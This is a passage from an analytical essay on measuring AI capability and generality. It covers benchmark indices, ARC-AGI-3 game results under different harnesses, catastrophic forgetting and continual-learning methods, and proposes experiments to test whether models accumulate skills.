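The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability, *C*. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*<sub>*b*</sub> and a slope α<sub>*b*</sub>, and the model's predicted score on it is

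1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C* − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points more capable should score 88%, and one 10 points less capable should score 12%. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a program searches for the values that best fit the known scores, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

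The formula assumes that each model has one ability, so the index itself can't be evidence that it does. Epoch AI reports that this one number predicts a model's separate scores very well, which is better evidence. Epoch also looked for a pattern in what the first component leaves unexplained, and found a second component of borderline significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at video and very hard mathematics. The five highest models on this "Claudiness" dimension all came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

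Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

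Later models show similar differences between companies. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall on an earlier calculation of the index, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. These gaps are small compared with the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. A company's priorities seem to shape its models' profiles a little, but most of the difference between old and new models appears across all domains.

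Which world we live in matters more for forecasting than for describing today's models. Progress could stay broad in either world, but in the contingent one, developers would have to pay for every improvement on every test, so it would stay broad only while they could afford the data and computing.

### Generality as a property of one system

A general factor describes a group of models and can't tell us how general any one of them is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure that directly by arranging tasks in order of difficulty. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

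Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

To measure how its successes are distributed, they also calculate *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The spread, *S*, and the generality, Γ, are then

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/*S*

Here are three systems with the same capability, on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10:

| What the system solves | Ψ | *M* | *S* | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
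| Everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5 and everything harder | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The first system is completely general in this sense, though not very capable, like an assistant that can do any simple task but no complicated ones. The definition also avoids one of Goldfeder and colleagues' objections to generality, because a finite system only has to solve everything up to some level to count as general.

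In one of the team's data sets, people and programs had to continue or fill in sequences of letters. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard sequences with regular steps but missed easy ones that followed another pattern. In another data set, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in their scores, yet some people were very general by the same measure. An individual can therefore be general even when the group has no strong general factor.

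*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) uses a version of the measure to argue that testers should assess generality without assuming a hidden intelligence behind it. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's formula only measures how far the difficulties of a system's successes are from their average. It would therefore give the first and third systems in the table the same generality, although the third fails all the easy tasks.

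The harder problem is deciding what counts as difficult. Counting the objects in a picture is easy for a person, but some models that pass law exams have trouble with it. Such a model will look uneven if testers rate difficulty by what people find hard, but it may look quite general if they rate it by what most models get wrong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow either approach, but where they can, they prefer to base difficulty on the task itself, for example on the number of smells a rat has to remember.

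### Predicting success on a new task

ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in April 2026, measures a task's difficulty on 18 scales instead of one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) explains that researchers rate a task's demands on scales that include attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. They run a model on many rated tasks to find the level of demand it can handle on each scale, then compare this profile with the demands of a task it hasn't tried.

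Suppose a model can handle specialist knowledge up to level 4 but reasoning only up to level 2. It will probably answer a question about an obscure drug correctly, but probably fail a level 4 logic puzzle that needs no specialist knowledge. A forecast based on its overall score would be the same for both questions.

The team says these predictions are accurate, and uses the scales to explain why people have long disagreed about whether language models can reason. Some "reasoning" tests require only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic and deep knowledge of a subject, so one side could report success and the other failure without either being wrong. The team also found that many benchmarks test abilities other than those they claim to. If so, some of the correlation between benchmarks may arise because tests labelled mathematics and science, for example, both partly test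 reading.

ADeLe's 18 scales don't have to correspond to 18 separate mechanisms in a model. A useful check would be to compare how well the full profile and a single overall score predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. If the full profile predicted much better, the single factor would be leaving out a lot that matters in practice.

### Uneven profiles

AI models can show a strong general factor even when their abilities are very uneven. Correlations between tests don't depend on the models' average score on each one. If every model were very good at law and very bad at counting, and newer models were slightly better at both, the two scores would correlate almost perfectly. Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share, so researchers have to compare models with something else, usually people.

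Hendrycks and co-authors (2025) defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability, taken from a standard theory of human mental abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that existing efforts, including this one, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own list, from Google DeepMind, has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

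Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to a system and a large sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then calculate what percentage of the adults the system beats in each faculty. A system that beat 99% of them at nine faculties and 5% at learning would average nearly 90% but be unable to do many ordinary jobs. Burnell and colleagues have so far drawn profiles only for hypothetical systems. They say good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody knows how large some of the gaps are.

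Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect the gaps in AI abilities to persist. They use "strange" to describe intelligence that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, with surprising errors even in a system's best subjects. They accept that general intelligence exists in roughly Legg and Hutter's sense, but deny that it can be reduced to one number, because equally sensible ways of weighting tasks can produce very different rankings.

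Factor analysis takes the weights from the data, but people still choose the tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point is strongest when we compare an AI system with a person, since each does some things far better than the other. It is weaker when we compare two language models from different years, because the newer one is usually better at nearly everything.

They advise testers not to treat a silly mistake as proof that a system lacks great general ability, or a high IQ test score as proof that it has any. Skill at IQ puzzles may go with wider abilities in people but not in machines.

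### Are the gaps closing?

The evidence since 2024 doesn't show a clear trend. Claude's weakness at mathematics may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports mathematics scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within a point of their general scores, a smaller gap than in earlier models. Claude's lead in software engineering has remained. But Epoch AI scales its mathematics and software scores to rise at the same pace as the general index, so these scores can't show whether models as a whole are catching up in one subject or falling behind in another.

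Models also remain very uneven from task to task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. In the same newsletter, they describe giving six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and finding that the models could not yet take over the work.

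New tests can make models look more uneven than they are, because a benchmark that the top models fail gets more attention than one they pass. Repeating Google DeepMind's protocol every year on the same ten faculties would avoid this problem.

### Changing one model

Researchers could test whether a common ability lies behind the scores by changing a single model instead of comparing different ones. Epoch AI suggests an easier test, which is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, and richer developers might still do better for many separate reasons.

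In a stronger experiment, researchers would train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, such as a new type of logic puzzle, chess problems or translating a rare language. They would then give every copy the same wide set of tests, none of which resembled any of the training tasks. They would also train another copy only on easy questions in the same formats, and subtract its gains from those of the other copies to remove the effect of tidier answers.

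If one ability underlies all the scores, practice that raises it should improve every test in proportion to the test's loading. Raising the ability by half a standard deviation should raise a test with a loading of 0.9 by 0.45 standard deviations, and one with a loading of 0.6 by 0.30. The pattern of gains should also be the same whichever skill a copy practised. If the abilities are separate, the gains should appear mainly on tests of the practised skill and similar ones, so the pattern should differ from copy to copy. Damaging a model and measuring the drop in its scores would be much weaker evidence, because a model that can no longer read the questions will fail every test.

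The five-domain training experiment in *To Mix or To Merge* comes closest to this, and its result falls between the two worlds. Practice carried over between mathematics, coding and science but hardly at all to tool use, so some of the models' abilities, but not all, seem to have shared a common basis.

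## Can a trained system learn an unfamiliar task and keep what it learned?

Most benchmarks measure what a model can already do at release, so they reveal little about whether it can learn new tasks. To keep learning across domains after release, a system would need to learn an unfamiliar task from a reasonable amount of experience and still remember it after learning several others. In 2026, models improved very quickly at picking up new tasks, at least in simple games. There is much less evidence that they can keep adding one skill to another.

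### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that tests how efficiently a player learns something new, which is Chollet's definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a square, but nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. In LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol and must turn it until it matches a target, then reach the goal before running out of energy. Some stations restore energy, but each works only once. A new player has to discover these rules by trial and error.

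The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and anything close to an existing game, so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it at the first attempt. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, so an ordinary person might not be able to solve them all.

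The score depends on how many actions the player takes, however long it thinks between them. In the original version, the score for a solved level was

level score = min(1, *h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI used. An unsolved level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 counts three times as much, and so on. Here is an invented game with three levels:

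| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Not solved | 0 |

The total is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 0.25, or 25%. The AI finished two of the three levels but scored this low because the formula squares its inefficiency and gives the most weight to the hardest level. The foundation also stops a run once the AI uses five times the human number of actions on a level.

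The foundation changed this scoring soon after the release. At first, *h* was the number of actions taken by the second-best human tester. In April, the foundation switched to a median player and let a level score up to 115%, so that unusually efficient play on one level could partly make up for a poor result on another. The score for the whole game had a separate cap. The new baseline is much easier to match. If the second-best tester needed 10 actions, the median tester 16 and the AI 20, the AI's score on that level would rise from 25% to 64%.

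The change made almost no difference to the scores of the models available at the time. The best of them scored 0.37% under the original rules and 0.50% under the revised ones. A player who matched the baseline on the first level of a six-level game and then gave up would score about 5%. The models were therefore failing most of the introductory levels, which a program pressing keys at random can occasionally finish.

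### Memory between moves

By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. That was still very low for a model that had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the shortfall to the harness, the software that passes the model each picture and carries out its moves.

A model of this kind reasons at length in private before it gives a short visible reply. The foundation's harness kept the replies and the record of play but discarded the private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

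OpenAI ran the same model with its reasoning preserved. When the context filled up, the software replaced older material with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the foundation's 25 published games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced roughly one-sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. The human average is below 100% partly because the baseline comes only from testers who finished a level, and many gave up.

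OpenAI has an obvious interest in a harness that suits its own models. But the foundation then tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with both harnesses on 55 unpublished games. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the scores below.

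| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better at its lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest without it. Keeping what it had worked out mattered much more than thinking harder about each move. Oddly, in the Standard column, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with a little. Perhaps a model that does no private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the notes, where the harness can't discard it.

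ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from either harness. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it sensibly prefers that harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to whether Astra can learn a new game, because the model can keep its reasoning between moves, as the human testers could. But the foundation can't see that reasoning, so outsiders can't check what the model carried forward.

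The foundation also admits that it wrongly predicted AI systems would need many more actions than people even once the systems could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

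### What the games leave out

The format and 25 of the games are public, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles on coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is the correct code for them, though the foundation's instructions had not mentioned it.

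The unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3 differ by design from the published ones, which makes the shortcut of practising on similar games harder but still possible. A model that had practised this way would still have to discover rules it had never met, but its ability to do so might be limited to games played on small coloured grids with a few keys.

Results on another set of games make that less likely. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, uses short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of grids. In one game, the player asks whether strings obey a hidden rule, then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each mistake. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with a basic harness, but only 11 at medium effort. Some of its ability to discover rules evidently carries over from coloured grids to text.

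The two kinds of game are still similar in that both are small and have a definite way to win. In ARC-AGI-3, the game world also does not change while the player thinks, and ARC Prize stresses that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of life. ARC Prize says it does not claim Astra is AGI.

The games have a more basic limit as a test of whether one system can learn across domains, because a player could score 100% on the whole benchmark while forgetting each game as soon as it ended. The designers wanted each game to be new, so they looked for pairs that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Knowing one game therefore gives little help with the next.

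### Notes and programs

A model can keep what it has learned in its context, in files it writes, or in its weights. OpenAI says a nearly full context can slightly impair performance. Compaction makes room only by discarding detail, as Patel found with Claude Code's summaries.

Written notes last longer and take up less room. During the games, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. One short line records the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west.

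One model can also give its notes to another. Agno, which sells software for building AI agents, says that Google's small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37% on ARC-AGI-3 games alone and 96% with notes from GPT-5.6. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If the notes described the same games, they were close to a walkthrough, and the result shows only that one model can use another's discoveries. That would still be useful in an office, where colleagues already know most of what a new employee needs to learn.

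Zeng and colleagues think prose is a poor way to store this kind of knowledge, because it is vague and gets worse each time a model rewrites it. Their harness, Schema, has the model write a program that predicts what each action will do. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far and reports each wrong prediction, which the model uses to correct the program. Once the predictions fit, the model can use the program to search for a good plan without making any real moves. Schema then carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction.

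In LS20, for instance, a program might predict that the symbol will stay orange when it passes over a certain square. If the symbol turns blue, the harness cancels the remaining moves and the model revises its rule for that square.

On the published games, Schema raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 58.7% to 99.2%. The comparison score already came from a harness that let the model keep notes and run code. To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest published games:

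| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking against past events | 62.3% |
| No tools for planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

These scores call for some caution because harness builders can study the published games. The foundation found that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. But Schema also helps with the text games, where Astra, running at maximum effort with Schema, won all 21.

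One of the detailed cases shows that forgetting can also happen outside neural networks. In a game called AR25, the player moves pieces and mirrors so that the reflections match a target. Without the checking tool, the model changed its program to deal with the current level. The program's predictions for that level improved, but the share of all past events it could reproduce dropped from 97.7% to 65.2%. The model had overwritten old knowledge in ordinary code that it could have read. With the checking tool, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the game's history.

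An agent that writes a file for each task can keep what it learned, but the files may have nothing to do with one another. After a year, it might have a thousand excellent files, have to find the right one each time, and be no quicker at learning a new task. People who hope that a system will build on its experience, rather than look it up, usually want some of that experience to change the model's weights.

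### Why training overwrites old skills

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it forgot how to add one. They called the general problem catastrophic interference, an older term for catastrophic forgetting.

Learning a new task can make a network forget an old one, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The old task is to give 2 when both inputs are 1, and training has set both weights to 1. The new task is to give 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, training changes only the first weight, raising it from 1 to 3. The network now gives 4 on the old task instead of 2.

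The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. It forgot the old task because training adjusted the weights only to reduce errors on the new one. Developers mix in old examples, despite the expense, so that training also reduces errors on the old task.

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind suggested a cheaper method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

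*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>new</sub>(θ) + (λ/2) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*<sub>*i*</sub> (θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>old</sup>)²

θ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>old</sup> is the value of weight *i* after the old task. *F*<sub>*i*</sub> estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Training can still move unimportant weights freely, while each important one behaves as if a spring were pulling it back.

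The table shows the method applied to two pairs of tasks in the two-weight network. In the second pair, the penalty on each weight is as strong as the pressure from the new task.

| Old task | New task | Weights after the old task | After ordinary training on the new task | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0 and 1 should give 1 | Inputs 1 and 1 should give 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 2): the old task now gives 2 | (2, 1): both are right |
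| Inputs 1 and 1 should give 2 | Inputs 1 and 0 should give 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 1): the old task now gives 4 | (2, 1): the old task gives 3 and the new one gives 2 |

In the first pair, the old task doesn't depend on the first weight, so the penalty leaves that weight free to change, and changing it is enough to learn the new task. In the second pair, both weights matter, and the network gets both tasks wrong. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how lowering one weight could make up for raising the other.

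Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried the method on a series of Atari games. One network learned several of them in turn without losing its ability to play the earlier ones, though it did not play as well as a separate network for each game would have. The method is most useful when a network has plenty of weights that its old tasks don't need. As the network learns more tasks, more of its weights become important to at least one of them, and the penalties increasingly keep the whole network from changing.

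### Networks that stop learning

Besides forgetting what it has learned, a network can also become worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta studied this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then moved on to another two kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. It never had to remember an earlier pair, but training on them still made it worse at learning new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler linear model achieves.

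Networks seem to lose their ability to learn new tasks because they lose the benefits of their random starting weights. These weights give a network's units many different responses, which training can then shape. Over a long series of tasks, more and more units stop responding to anything, others come to duplicate one another, and the weights grow large and slow to change. Dohare and colleagues fixed much of this by continually resetting a very small number of the least useful units to fresh random values, and their networks kept learning.

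Resetting units keeps a network able to learn, but it partly conflicts with penalizing changes to weights, which protects what the network already knows. A system that learned for years would need both to keep learning and to retain what it knew. It is less clear how much loss of plasticity matters for today's language models, which are far larger than the networks in these experiments and go through a limited number of training stages before the company builds a successor. It would matter much more for a model that updated itself every night.

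### Recent methods

Some of the best recent results come from changing only a small part of the network. In the October 2025 paper *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, described a language model that has a very large table of memory entries and uses only a few of them for each token. They taught the model new facts by updating only the entries it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text.

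Researchers compared three ways of teaching a model the same facts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on a set of older questions by 89%, and training a small set of extra weights lowered it by 71%. Updating selected memory entries lowered it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. However, a fact is much easier to confine to a few entries than a skill such as editing video, which may depend on weights throughout the network.

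In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model skills by using it as both teacher and student. The model gives better answers with a worked example in its context, and training adjusts its weights so that it gives those better answers without the example. The student learns from answers it wrote itself, as in the distillation that DeepSeek uses, and this tends to change the weights less than training on answers from another source.

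The researchers report that a single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones, whereas ordinary imitation caused forgetting. This is the recent result closest to what Patel wants. The method moves a lesson from the context into the weights, much as Karpathy supposes sleep does for people. But the researchers chose the skills and supplied the examples, and the model learned only a handful of skills, while an ordinary job involves thousands of small lessons.

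Google's *Nested Learning*, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues in November 2025, proposes a more thorough redesign. It adds blocks of weights that change at different speeds, between the fast-changing context and the fixed weights of an ordinary language model. The fast blocks can learn from the current page, and the slow ones should retain for longer what has proved useful.

Hope, a model built on this plan, did better than comparable standard models at predicting text and at finding details in long documents. It was small, with at most about 1.3 billion weights. Most of the tests also concerned language and long texts, so they are good evidence for a better kind of memory but only slight evidence that such a model could learn one job after another for years.

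### Products that learn from use

At least one widely used product updates its model's weights based on what its users do. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, from September 2025, the company explained that it trains the model on these reactions and releases new versions during the day. Releasing a new version and collecting data on it took about two hours.

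The company gave an example of how it could set the rewards. An accepted suggestion might earn 0.75, a rejected one might cost 0.25, and making no suggestion would earn nothing. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to keep quiet unless it has at least a 25% chance of being right.

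So a deployed model can learn from experience throughout the day. But Tab learns only one family of tasks, from reactions that arrive within seconds and are easy to score, and engineers designed the whole learning setup. It also learns from all its users together, so it improves for the average programmer rather than adapting to one programmer's habits. As far as their makers have disclosed, the general-purpose assistants still don't update their weights between releases.

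### A test of learning that accumulates

To find out whether a system builds on what it has learned, researchers would have to give it a long series of very different tasks and measure how much experience it needed for each. The series might include a coloured-grid game, a text game with hidden rules, an invented language, an office program without a manual, and a simulated robot arm with unusual joints. The system could keep notes and update its own weights, but engineers couldn't intervene between tasks. Its notes would have to be much shorter than a full record of its experience, so that it couldn't store everything.

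Other copies of the system would each start fresh on one of the tasks. If the experienced copy learned the tenth task faster than a fresh copy, its earlier learning must have helped. Researchers would shuffle the order for different copies, in case some tasks were easier than others. At the end they would test the experienced copies on their first task again, without new practice. The numbers below are invented, for a case where a fresh copy needs 400 actions to learn the tenth task.

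| What the experienced copy is doing | Actions it needs for the tenth task | Share of its first-task skill it still has |
|---|---|---|
| Storing each task separately | 400 | 95% |
| Learning how to learn, but forgetting | 200 | 30% |
| Losing the ability to learn | 700 | 95% |
| Accumulating | 200 | 95% |

Current agents with good notes would probably do well on the retest, since a program that solved a game in January will still solve it in June. It is much harder to predict how much the earlier tasks would help an agent learn the tenth. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect some help even if the tenth task shared no subject matter with the earlier ones. Goldfeder and colleagues would expect most of the help to come from earlier tasks that closely resembled it. Shuffling the order of the tasks would show which ones had helped.

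Some of the saved effort might come from habits that have little to do with the tasks, such as trying every key once before making a plan. That would still be learning, but the gains would probably stop growing after the first few tasks. A much longer series would show whether effort per task was still falling by the fiftieth. The researchers could also delete the notes before a later task to see how much of the advantage was in the weights.

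The last task in the series should require rules from two earlier tasks, such as using an office program whose menus are in the invented language. The system should get no reminder that either earlier task is relevant. People should complete the same series over the same number of weeks, because nobody knows how well a person would remember the first game after learning 49 other tasks.
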